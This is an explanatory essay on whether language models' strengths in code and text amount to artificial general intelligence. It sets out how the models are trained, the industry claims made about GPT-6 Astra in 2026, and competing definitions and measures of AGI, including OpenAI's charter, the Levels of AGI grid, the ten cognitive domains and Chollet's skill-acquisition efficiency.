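# Whether language models' coding and writing abilities count as general intelligence that could transform society

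## The dispute and the terms it needs

Language models are neural networks that have learned to predict text, and most have had further training to follow instructions and solve problems. Their most visible uses are writing software, drafting documents and suggesting ideas. Researchers, executives and economists disagree about whether these strengths show general intelligence, and about whether the technology could change society as much as the industrial revolution did. Much of the argument uses the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), which roughly means AI with broad abilities at about the human level. Definitions of AGI differ enough that the same model can qualify under one and fail under another.

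Sceptics see a language model as a useful but narrow tool that is good at code, first drafts and brainstorming. They compare it to a spreadsheet, which is worth money even though nobody expects it to become a mind.

The usual reply is that language models are not narrow. A narrow AI is competent in only one domain. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world chess champion in 1997, could not play draughts. A single language model can write code, draft prose and brainstorm with the same network, which no earlier narrow system could do, and it can also translate a lease or explain a tax form.

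This seems right as an objection to the word. A sceptic can still answer that code, drafts and ideas are all text, so a language model has only one domain, but a domain that covers most desk work is hard to call narrow. The bigger gap in the objection is that a model's breadth doesn't show how capable it is. Musser treats breadth and capability as independent dimensions in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, where a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow and the first large language models were general but barely articulate. Someone who calls today's models general because of their breadth may agree on every fact with someone who denies it because the models still fail at things people can do.

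The dispute involves three separate questions: whether skill at code and text is evidence of wider skill, which definition of "general" should decide that, and whether large economic change depends on the answer. Proving that language models are or are not AGI would leave open how much they will matter, because economic change may not depend on generality. The steam engine had no intelligence and remade the British economy, while a system with every ability of a human professional would change little if it cost more to run than the professional's salary. Some researchers therefore prefer to speak of transformative AI, which they define by its effect on society and not by its abilities.

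Most of the evidence on ability comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare systems. Across benchmarks, language models have a jagged profile, meaning that they are far above human level on some tasks and below it on others that people find no harder. A good score on a hard task therefore doesn't establish that a model can do an easier one. An employer who watches a person solve a hard programming problem can assume that the person can also count the chairs in the room, but would have to check this separately for a language model.

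### How a language model gets its abilities

Developers first collect an enormous quantity of text, including web pages, books and public code, and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network takes in a stretch of text and outputs a probability for every token that might come next. The training algorithm then calculates a penalty of −log p, where p is the probability the network gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 when p is one half and about 4.6 when p is one in a hundred. The algorithm adjusts the network's weights, which are its internal numbers, to make the penalty a little smaller, and repeats this over trillions of tokens.

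Training a language model to predict text rewards a good deal of knowledge about the world that nobody programs in, such as grammar and geography, although people disagree about how much. A network that must continue "the capital of Mongolia is" incurs a smaller penalty if its weights encode the answer, and a network halfway through a computer program predicts the next part more accurately if it keeps track of what each variable holds.

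The model produced by this stage continues text but does not reliably do what a user wants, so developers train it further on examples of good responses and on people's ratings. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training algorithm strengthens whatever scored well. This works best on checkable tasks, meaning tasks whose results a computer can score.

Suppose the task is to fix a bug in a program that comes with a set of tests. In a common form of the method, the model writes, say, sixteen attempts, and software runs the tests on each. Four attempts pass and score 1, and twelve fail and score 0. The average score is 0.25, so each success is 0.75 above average and each failure is 0.25 below. The algorithm changes the weights to make the successful attempts more probable, in proportion to 0.75, and the failed ones less probable, in proportion to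 0.25. Then it moves on to another task. No person has to know how to fix the bug, and the model can learn methods that nobody wrote down for it to copy, which there is much less reason to expect from text prediction alone.

Finally, developers put the model in a loop. The model writes a command, software runs it in a terminal or a browser and returns the output as text, and the model uses that output to write its next command, until the task is done. A model working this way is called an agent, and the software that supplies its tools, memory and instructions is called the harness. The harness can greatly affect the results. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) reported that OpenAI's newest model scored 99.9% on a benchmark of unfamiliar problems with an elaborate harness and 66% with the benchmark's standard one. Claims about what a model can do are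 often about the model and its harness together.

Code suits this process at every step. Public archives hold vast numbers of programs, many with a record of each bug and its fix. Tests give a score in seconds and cost almost nothing to run. The whole job takes place on a computer, where an agent can act and then see any error messages.

Judgement has few of these advantages. Should a firm hire this applicant? Is this the right way to open a letter to a grieving client? No program returns a 1 or a 0. Developers can ask people to rate the answers, or train a second model to imitate the raters, but the algorithm then strengthens what raters like, which may differ from what is correct. Sometimes the world does deliver a verdict, as when the new employee turns out well or badly, but it takes a year and comes once, and reinforcement learning needs attempts by the thousand. (Programming has its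 own share of judgement. Tests can show that a program runs. They are poor at showing that another engineer will be able to maintain it, or that anybody needed it.)

Code can be scored automatically, so we should expect it near the top of the jagged profile largely regardless of how intelligent the model is. This helps the sceptic, because it weakens the inference from brilliant programming to general brilliance. It doesn't settle the dispute, because training on code might also improve other skills, an effect researchers call transfer, and only experiments can show whether it does.

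### From research banner to company goal

The first researchers to take up the term AGI were a small group on the edge of their field. In Musser's account, they persisted through the "AI winter" of the 1990s, when funding and expectations were low and most researchers kept to specialised systems. Ben Goertzel, a member of the group, recalls that if you talked about building real thinking machines, "people thought you were a nutcase". The term had appeared in print by 1997, and Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin used it as the title of a book of papers in 2007. The group wanted machines with broad abilities. They expected machines to pass the human level eventually and go on to superintelligence, but they attached no special importance to passing that level, which Goertzel still calls "an arbitrary point".

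OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, made AGI its stated goal and shifted the discussion from minds to jobs. Its charter describes AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Fast Company Middle East's *OpenAI unleashes Astra, its most capable and controversial model yet* presents this wording alongside the company's latest claims. OpenAI has also used a looser definition, "generally smarter than humans", which requires a different kind of evidence. As the term spread through Silicon Valley and began to influence investment, it gained more meanings. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, told Musser that many people who now say AGI mean superintelligence, or are really asking whether the machine is conscious.

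Agüera y Arcas is among those who consider the question settled. In 2023, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford University argued in an essay that AGI had already arrived, because the language models of the day could do things that nobody had directly trained them to do. Melanie Mitchell, who studies cognition in people and machines at the Santa Fe Institute, told Science Friday that she dislikes the term. She finds it ill-defined and thinks it wrongly implies that humans have general intelligence. In her view, humans have a set of specific abilities suited to the environments they live in. If Mitchell is right about people, "as general as a human" is a much less demanding standard than it sounds, and a less clear one.

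By the summer of 2025, even some promoters of the term "AGI" had become less enthusiastic about it. Fortune (2025) described a "vibe shift" in the industry. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, had said in April that AGI would come within three to five years, but a few months later he urged Silicon Valley to stop fixating on superhuman AI. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, called AGI "not a super-useful term".

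### September 2026

Altman had not changed his mind about the term a year later. Sources' *Trailer* announced a long interview with him for 1 September 2026, two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him in that interview calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would not matter because people at OpenAI think in terms of continuous progress towards superintelligence. He still used the term himself. Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that, at a preview of Astra for important customers, he said he expected it to be the first model to invent new things that matter, and called that "a very AGI-like thing".

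Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, went further in a briefing for reporters on 3 September, the day of the release. Outlets quoted different remarks, some firmer than others. The firmest is "I think we're there", which The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026) takes from the Washington Post. NDTV, relying on The Verge, has a version that begins "For me personally". Forlini, covering the briefing for Fortune, reports him saying more cautiously that it was "not unreasonable" to feel that the AGI era had begun, and that it would be reasonable, if one wanted, to call Astra the first AGI model. Brockman closed the briefing with the sentence quoted in the headline of Fried's *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

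This was Brockman's personal opinion. He told the reporters that he left it to others to decide whether Astra qualified, and NDTV notes that OpenAI's own documents on the model don't formally declare that it does. He had been vaguer in an interview with Ben Thompson of the newsletter Stratechery, recorded before the launch. According to Bu Shuqing's Chinese summary for Wallstreetcn, he thought that the previous model, Astra, or perhaps the next one would cross most people's threshold for AGI. At the briefing he still called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing", according to The New Stack, as cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*.

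Brockman's reason for saying the "AGI era" had arrived was computer use. Until recently, engineers had to write a separate connector for each program they wanted a model to operate. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes his complaint that this had held the field back. Astra works through the screen, as a person does, so in principle it can use any software that a person can. That is a fair argument for breadth, but it sets no standard for how well or how reliably a model must do the work to count as AGI.

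Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, wrote on X on Sunday 6 September that "AGI has arrived". Nvidia makes the chips on which OpenAI trained Astra. The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) points out that OpenAI's chief scientist was calling for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns the same day. According to TechSpot (2026), this was Huang's second such announcement of the year. In the first, he cited the popularity of AI agents such as OpenClaw as evidence. Investors were apparently unmoved, since Roytburg (2026) promises in the headline of *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* to explain why the market does not care.

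Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of claims made for language models, replied within hours that Huang had given "no evidence and no definitions", and called the post an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". Both quotations come from Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, which agrees with Marcus about Huang but also criticizes Marcus. Forrester objects that Marcus had helped write a definition of AGI but now argued from ten requirements in a bet of his, several of which look more like requirements for superintelligence. The complaint has some force, because a critic who asks for a definition should be willing to keep to one.

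The claims immediately raised questions about commercial motive. Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he agreed with Altman about the marketing, but that the term was hardly meaningless to a company that needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising money. OpenAI, valued at more than $852 billion, was preparing to sell shares to the public. Nvidia's commercial interest is even more obvious. Commercial motive is a reason to want better evidence from Brockman and Huang, but it doesn't affect whether they are right.

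Walsh said he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive capabilities, and would eat his hat if nobody found trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. He is very likely right about the eight-year-old, because these models' abilities are so uneven. But the standard in OpenAI's charter is "most economically valuable work", not all human cognitive capabilities, so Brockman could still be correct by the charter even if Astra fails at many things a child can do.

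Rebecca Johnson, who works on AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, criticised the charter's standard itself in the same article. She said that what counts as economically valuable depends on wages, regulation and what a society chooses to reward, and that using it as the standard puts productivity above care or ethical judgement. She also objected to the alternative, "generally smarter than humans", because it doesn't specify which humans, smarter at what, or using which tools. Johnson does not believe that Astra is AGI, because she thinks no definition is stable enough to judge it by. Her argument is equally a reason to doubt Brockman's claim that "we're there" and any confident denial of it.

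## Definitions that count what a system can do

Johnson is partly right that definitions of AGI are too unstable to judge Astra by, but some are quite specific. The best-known of these set a standard of performance across a range of tasks, and any system that meets it counts as AGI, however it works inside. One way to compare these definitions is to apply them to an imaginary system that is excellent at code and text and hopeless at everything else, which is roughly how the sceptic sees a language model.

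### OpenAI's charter

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines an AGI as a system that is "highly autonomous", meaning it works largely unsupervised, and that can "outperform humans", not just equal them, at most economically valuable work.

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out that the charter leaves open which tasks qualify and what "most" means. Half of all working hours is a different target from half of all wages, because cleaners and carers work many hours for little pay. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes a definition from Ben Mann, a co-founder of Anthropic, that specifies how to count the work. An agent passes Mann's "Economic Turing Test" for a job when an employer hires it without knowing that it is an AI. Mann calls an AI transformative if it passes for half of all jobs, weighted by money, but his test would suit the charter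 about as well.

Physical work is a larger gap. The imaginary system fails if the charter covers all paid work, because it cannot lay a brick or lift a patient. It might pass if the charter covers only work done on a computer, because much of that work is reading and writing. OpenAI closed its robotics division in 2021, and *Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) takes this as a sign that the company did not have physical work in mind.

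It is unclear whether current models meet the charter's definition. *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), from the AGI Society, a research association, collects OpenAI's figures for GPT-6 Astra, including 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark of computer use, and 57.9% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which sets tasks in a command-line terminal. A system that fails more than a quarter of the first set of tasks and more than two fifths of the second does not appear to outperform people at most work. But the tasks may be hard for people too, and the charter's definition requires a comparison with human workers. Brockman's claim "I think we're there" is therefore unproven by his own company's definition, though it could still be true.

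*事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), published on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, recounts that a contract of October 2025 required an independent panel of experts to confirm any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. Confirmation would have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods, which was otherwise due to end in 2030. In April 2026 the two companies, which had the strongest reason to make the charter's definition of AGI work, found it easier to replace the panel with fixed dates, 2030 for the payments and 2032 for Microsoft's licence to the models.

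### Levels of breadth and skill

Morris and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, wanted to replace the single threshold with a grid. One side of the grid is generality. A narrow system handles a clearly scoped set of tasks, while a general one handles a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. The other side is performance, in five levels above "No AI":

| Level | Standard |
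|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to or somewhat better than an unskilled person |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults |
| 4. Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human |

The phrase "skilled adults" makes the standard much harder to meet than it looks, because from level 2 up it compares a system with people who have the skill in question. A model that writes English is measured against fluent, literate adults, and a model that writes code is measured against programmers. A system's general rating is the level it reaches on most cognitive tasks, so a few excellent results do not raise it.

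The imaginary system would get a high rating for narrow ability and a low one for general ability. Morris and colleagues likewise rated the language models of September 2023 Competent at short essays and simple coding but only Emerging at most other things, including mathematics and factual accuracy, so they called them "Emerging AGI" overall. On this scale, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were right in 2023 that AGI had arrived, but only at the lowest level.

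That rating is out of date. Mathematics was a weakness then, but OpenAI now reports that Astra scores 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of research-level problems. Whether Astra has reached "Competent AGI" is hard to say, because Morris and colleagues deliberately proposed no list of tasks. They also left the pass mark vague. Their definition refers to "most" cognitive tasks, but when they discuss testing, they expect the required share to be very high, though probably below 100%. A model with uneven abilities could easily be Competent at 70% of the tasks, which would meet the definition but fail the test.

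"Levels of AGI" matches the definition in OpenAI's charter to level 4, Exceptional AGI, and most other definitions to level 2. If that is correct, a model could be AGI by most definitions and still be two levels short of OpenAI's. But the charter's placement depends on a strict reading of "outperform humans". Reading it as "outperform the typical worker" would put the charter much closer to level 2.

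Another scale, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, grades breadth. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) gives a version in which step 1 is mastery of a single task such as one game, step 3 is mastery of several domains that draw on different abilities, step 4 covers the majority of human cognitive domains and step 5 covers all of them. A system that could code, argue and write fiction would reach step 3, so it would be neither narrow nor fully general.

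### What people can typically do

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, suggested that Goertzel use the term AGI in the title of his book. In Google DeepMind's podcast interview *The Arrival of AGI with Shane Legg (co-founder of DeepMind)* (2025), Legg calls an AI "minimal AGI" if it can do at least "the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do". He chose this bar because a lower one would include systems that fail at ordinary things, and a higher one would exclude many people. His "full AGI" could do everything human minds can, including developing new theories in physics and composing great symphonies.

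Legg also proposes a two-stage test. Testers first assemble perhaps thousands of tasks on which they know how people typically perform, and a system that fails any of them is not minimal AGI. If it passes them all, a team gets a month or two to find a cognitive task that people can typically do and the system can't. The team may look inside the system and try whatever they like. If they find such a task, the system fails.

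The imaginary system would fail within the first hour. It could not say which of two cars in a photograph is larger when one is further away, a task Legg cites as a weakness of the models of December 2025. He thought they also learned poorly over extended periods, as a new employee must, and concluded that minimal AGI had not arrived. He gave it a 50% chance of arriving by 2028. Astra, released nine months later, probably fails too. Walsh's challenge about the eight-year-old is an informal version of Legg's second stage, and under Legg's rule a single failure is enough to disqualify a system.

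Marcus dislikes this standard for the opposite reason. Legg once phrased it online as better than typical human performance on virtually all the cognitive tasks people typically do. In *No, Virginia, AGI is not imminent*, Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts. His own definition, which Morris and colleagues quote, requires resourcefulness and reliability comparable to a human's. A system could do each of Legg's tasks at the typical level when given it, and still not be resourceful enough to cope when the tasks are jumbled together.

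### Ten cognitive domains

The most detailed definition comes from *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025), whose 33 authors include Marcus, Bengio and Eric Schmidt. The paper defines AGI as an AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in "cognitive versatility and proficiency", meaning the range of its abilities and its skill in each. This is the definition that Forrester reproached Marcus for abandoning. To make it measurable, the paper uses the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which sorts mental abilities into broad groups. Psychologists developed the theory over decades from patterns in people's scores on many kinds of mental test, and most modern intelligence tests draw on it.

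A standard list has sixteen groups of abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues left out six physical or sensory groups, such as smell and touch, and derived ten domains from the rest, splitting long-term memory into storage and retrieval. Each domain is worth 10%, and a total score of 100% means AGI.

| Domain (10% each) | Examples of what it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
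|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Comprehension, composition, proofreading | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Deduction, induction, planning | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Holding and changing words, sounds, images | 2% | 4% |
| Long-term memory storage | Remembering yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
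| Long-term memory retrieval | Fluency, avoiding invented facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Recognising, reasoning about and making images | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm, musical judgement | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Reading rate, reaction time | 3% | 3% |
| **Total** | | **27%** | **57%** |

Programming is not on the list because Hendrycks and colleagues wanted to measure basic mental abilities rather than specialised know-how. A model's most lucrative skill therefore adds nothing directly to its score. Hendrycks and colleagues excluded profit as a measure for a related reason. OpenAI and Microsoft had reportedly once set the threshold for AGI at $100 billion of profit, and the researchers reply that the iPhone earned billions without being intelligent.

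GPT-4 is close to the imaginary system. The version tested could not see or hear, and its 27% came from knowledge, text, some mathematics and its speed at handling them. A flawless text-only system with no lasting memory would get roughly half of the available points. That is surprisingly high for text alone, but by this definition a system that is excellent at code and text is still well short of AGI.

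The most important result is that both models scored zero on every part of memory storage, because neither stored new information durably. The tests include recalling an address that the user mentioned earlier in the day and formatting a balance sheet to a standard agreed that week. The points available are split between linking unrelated items (4%), remembering the gist of events (3%) and remembering exact details (3%). Hendrycks and colleagues compare the models' lack of lasting memory to amnesia.

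Some of the weights are odd. Planning is worth 1%, as much as keeping a musical beat and less than having a natural-sounding voice. An employer would probably weight these abilities differently. The paper acknowledges that other weightings would be reasonable, and it weights the domains equally to reward breadth.

The scores of 27% and 57% describe models from 2023 and 2025, and in August 2026 the project website of Hendrycks and colleagues still listed no others. Two later changes would probably raise a newer model's score. GPT-5 earned none of the 4 percentage points available for avoiding invented facts. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI's launch page put GPT-6 Astra's hallucination rate at 4.2%. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also describes an experimental feature in the company's coding tool that lets the model keep notes and search earlier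 work that no longer fits in its context window, the text it can take in at once.

With good notes, Astra might well recall the address or the balance-sheet standard and so earn points on the tests. But Hendrycks and colleagues call such arrangements "capability contortions", in which a strength compensates for a weakness, and they doubt that long contexts can replace memory on tasks that need weeks of accumulated experience. This is in some tension with their promise to measure what a system can do, since a person with a poor memory can still keep appointments by using a good diary. If the notes do fail after a few weeks, a longer test would show it, so no rule against them would be needed.

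### The dispute over averaging

Adding up the ten domains is the same as taking their ordinary average, or arithmetic mean, which lets strengths make up for weaknesses. If a system scores 100 in five domains and 20 in the other five, its arithmetic mean is (5 × 100 + 5 × 20) / 10 = 60. Its geometric mean, the tenth root of all ten scores multiplied together, is √(100 × 20), or about 45. Its harmonic mean, ten divided by the sum of the reciprocals, is 10 / (5/100 + 5/20), or about 33. A system with 60 in every domain would get 60 on all three, so the gap between the means measures how uneven the scores are.

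*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (Fourati, 2025) argues that the arithmetic mean is the wrong way to score general intelligence. People's abilities depend on one another, since reasoning needs working memory and learning needs long-term memory, and the weakest component limits the whole in many engineered systems. Hendrycks and colleagues partly agree. They warn that a system that scored 90% overall but zero on memory storage would be severely impaired, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability along with the total.

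Fourati's alternative starts from a formula that contains all three averages. With the scores written as fractions between 0 and 1, it is

M(p) = [(s₁ᵖ + s₂ᵖ + … + s₁₀ᵖ) / 10]^(1/p).

Setting p to 1 gives the arithmetic mean and −1 the harmonic mean, and as p approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean. The lower p is, the more the weakest domains matter. Fourati does not pick one value. He calculates M for the whole range from −1 to 1 and takes the average of the results. GPT-5 gets 24% on this measure and GPT-4 gets 7%. (His arithmetic mean for GPT-5 is 58%, one point above the published total.)

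The principle is sensible, but the score of 24% is less reliable than it looks. A single zero makes the geometric and harmonic means zero, so Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one in a million. The choice of floor affects the averages, although he describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. With a floor of one in a hundred, GPT-5's published scores would give a geometric mean of about 39% instead of the reported 16%, and a coherence-based score of about 36% instead of 24%. The tests can't show whether GPT-5's memory score should be one in a hundred or one in a million.

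Fourati also simulates a successor to GPT-5 that scores 30% for memory storage and is otherwise identical. The arithmetic mean rises by only three points, but on the published scores, the coherence-based measure more than doubles, to about 54%. So if a model's notes count as even a mediocre memory, we can infer little about the models of late 2026 from his low score for GPT-5.

Fourati supports GPT-5's score of 24%, rather than 58%, by comparing both with its results on ARC-AGI-2, an outside benchmark of unfamiliar puzzles. Two versions of the model scored about 18% and 10% on it, which is closer to 24%. This is weak evidence because percentages on different tests have no common scale, and a harder or easier set of puzzles would have changed how closely the scores matched.

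### No accepted test

A week after Astra's release, the AGI Society compared the model with every well-known proposal it could find. It observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had specified a definition, a test or a threshold, and wrote that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI." Google DeepMind's *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) had acknowledged in March that the field lacked empirical tools for evaluating general intelligence. Its framework is another list of cognitive faculties, with a procedure for testing each.

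The proposals the Society compares have little in common. Turing's imitation game tests conversation. The Lovelace test requires a system to create something its designers cannot account for. Goertzel suggested that a robot should enrol at a university and earn a degree, and Nils Nilsson, one of the founders of AI research, suggested that a machine should be able to do the jobs people are paid for. Astra has no direct results on many of these tests. Even for Turing's, the oldest, the Society had to rely on evidence from earlier GPT models. The results Astra does have are mixed. It scored 57.2% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level academic questions, and achieved a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, though that score depends on the harness.

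Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, have the most concrete list. They made a bet on what AI will be able to do by the end of 2027, and treat success on eight of ten tasks as strong evidence of generality:

1. Follow a new film, including its plot twists and jokes, and answer questions about the characters.
2. Do the same for a new novel.
3. Write engaging short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts.
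4. Learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
5. Write persuasive legal briefs without making up cases.
6. Produce more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
7. Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize, with little or no human help.
8. Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar, on the same terms.
9. Make scientific discoveries of Nobel quality, on the same terms.
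10. Convert arbitrary mathematical proofs from ordinary language into a form that a computer can check.

Marcus had earlier proposed five tasks, one of which was to cook in an unfamiliar kitchen. The list of ten leaves out cooking and is largely a test of code and text. Seven of its tasks have a text or a program as their product or subject, and an eighth, the scientific discovery, could be theoretical. The imaginary system could therefore complete eight tasks without understanding a film or playing a game, and Marcus, one of AI's best-known critics, would have to accept that as strong evidence of general intelligence.

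The list also raises the question of what counts as one system. Within days of the claims about Astra, OpenAI disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. According to the company, an unreleased model produced the proof, and Astra then helped formalise and verify it. If the proof holds up under independent review, there is a strong case that the two models together completed task 9 and part of task 10. But as the AGI Society points out, abilities spread across several systems do not all belong to Astra.

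### Hard cases

A definition of general intelligence should classify people sensibly, and several of these don't. An intelligent adult who cannot code would lose no points for this under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, and Legg's test suite would presumably omit coding, since most people can't do it. But on the Marcus–Brundage list, the same person would fail the programming task and almost certainly the formal proofs, so they would have to write a prize-winning book and a prize-winning screenplay and make a Nobel-quality discovery to reach eight. No individual meets the charter's definition, because nobody outperforms humans at most economically valuable work. That matters little if the charter describes an economic threshold, but it makes the charter a poor guide to whether something is intelligent.

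A person would also find it hard to qualify as "Competent AGI." Morris and colleagues would compare a good lawyer with the median physicist at physics and the median translator at translation, and the lawyer would fall far below both. Legg's first stage allows no failures, so someone who can do 990 of a thousand ordinary tasks would not reach it. What Legg calls typical human ability is a composite of many people, each of whom has gaps. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues more generally that "human-level" has no fixed comparison group, and *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) goes further and denies that human cognition is general at all.

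Blind experts are the most awkward case for a score that penalises imbalance. A blind professor who is flawless in nine of the ten domains but scores zero for visual processing has an arithmetic mean of 90%, which is a little harsh but recognisable. Fourati's formula gives about 38%, nearer to GPT-5's score than to AGI, which is too low for someone who holds down a demanding job. A zero for memory storage would justify a low score, because a person who retained nothing from one day to the next could not do the job. Fourati is therefore right that some weaknesses limit everything else a person can do, but his formula treats all ten domains as equally indispensable, when which ones are indispensable depends on the work.

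A pocket calculator gets at most 3% under Hendrycks and colleagues' weights, for arithmetic and for speed with numbers. Morris and colleagues put it at level 0, "No AI", although it beats every human at arithmetic, and beating every human is their standard for level 5. Level 0 evidently serves to exclude things that nobody wants to call AI rather than to measure performance.

*Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026) objects that a large enough collection of narrow skills could come close to meeting a performance definition without having whatever the definition's inventors were trying to capture. A developer might train a system separately on every task in Legg's first stage, and its score would look the same as that of a system that can learn the next task unaided. The ten domains have the same weakness, since, as *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) notes, they cover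 many areas but do not require a system to transfer its skills to new conditions. Legg's second stage is the best protection, because the searchers can invent tasks that the developer never trained for. Morris and colleagues similarly propose that testers keep adding new tasks and that learning a new skill be one of them.

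## Definitions that measure how a system learns

Some researchers would define intelligence entirely by how a system learns. In their view, even a long list of skills is weak evidence of intelligence, because a developer with enough examples can produce almost any skill. Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner formerly at Meta, argues on these grounds that today's language models aren't intelligent. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity "in the foothills of the singularity"* quotes his paraphrase of the psychologist Jean Piaget: "Intelligence is not what you know, it's what you do when you don't know."

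If LeCun is right, the imaginary system's coding ability proves very little. We would also need to know how much training the ability took and how the system handles problems unlike any in that training.

### Legg and Hutter's measure

Eighteen years before he described "minimal AGI", Shane Legg worked out a much more abstract definition with Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), they compared definitions by psychologists and condensed them into one, the "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned it into a formula:

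Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E.

- π is the system under assessment. Formally it is a rule that takes everything that has happened so far and gives the next action.
- μ is an environment, such as a game or a maze. At each turn it sends the system an observation and a reward, and the rewards define the goal.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward the system can expect to collect in that environment. No environment can pay out more than 1 in total.
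- E is the set of all such environments that are computable, meaning that a computer program could specify how they behave.
- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight. Every extra bit of complexity halves it.

One of Legg and Hutter's examples is a game in which the player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which is right half the time. If each coin instead lands heads nine times in ten, guessing two is right 81% of the time and guessing one only 18%. Both versions of the game are in E, and the system isn't told which it is playing, so it scores well on both only if it notices the bias and changes its guess. The formula has no term for learning, but learning raises a system's score because nobody could build in the right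 behaviour for every environment in advance.

The weights favour breadth. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one that takes 20 bits has a weight of about one in a million. Deep Blue gets a very low score because chess takes a fairly long program to describe and Deep Blue scores almost nothing in any other environment. Legg and Hutter rank it below a crude program that records its observations, actions and rewards, and then mostly repeats whatever worked. The imaginary system would do badly for the same reason, however valuable its code was to an employer. Real language models are harder to score, since almost any of these environments can be written out as text.

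Nobody can calculate the score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this but argue that a definition need not be a test. Mathematicians, for example, define a random sequence as one without any pattern, although no finite set of checks can prove that a sequence has none. This defence is fair, but Legg and Hutter still cannot say how high a human would score. They even wonder whether people would do much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

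The weights are also open to dispute. Legg and Hutter justify them by Occam's razor, the principle that the simplest explanation consistent with the evidence is preferable, but *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) rejects that justification. The weights also depend on the programming language used to measure program length. *Universal Intelligence* treats this effect as small, since changing the language adds at most a fixed number of bits. But K is an exponent, so 20 extra bits reduce an environment's weight by a factor of about a million. Two researchers who chose different languages could therefore rank the same two systems in opposite orders.

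### Chollet's definition

François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, proposed a definition in 2019 that puts the cost of learning into the formula. ARC Prize, a foundation he later started with Mike Knoop, still uses it. Intelligence, on this definition, is "skill-acquisition efficiency over a scope of tasks". In simplified form, a system's score on one task is

(skill reached × generalisation difficulty) / (prior knowledge + experience),

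and its intelligence is the average over all the tasks in the chosen scope. Prior knowledge is the part of the solution that the system had before it started. Experience is the information it took in while learning. Generalisation difficulty is how unlike the practice cases the test cases are, and it is close to zero when a solution to the practice cases also solves the test.

Suppose two systems become equally good at a card game. Both begin with 10 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 10 units of experience to reach that level and the other needs 1,990. If intelligence is skill divided by the sum of knowledge and experience, the denominators are 20 and 2,000, so the first system is a hundred times as intelligent on this task.

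This is why Chollet thinks a system's skills prove little about its intelligence. ARC Prize says that developers with unlimited training data can "buy" skill, and public archives and automatic tests make coding skill unusually easy to acquire this way. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper by the foundation, applies the argument to language models, saying they can automate a field only if their training covered the necessary knowledge and something can check the answers exactly. It adds that human reasoning is not bound by knowledge of a field. That seems overstated, because an excellent lawyer may reason badly about a broken engine.

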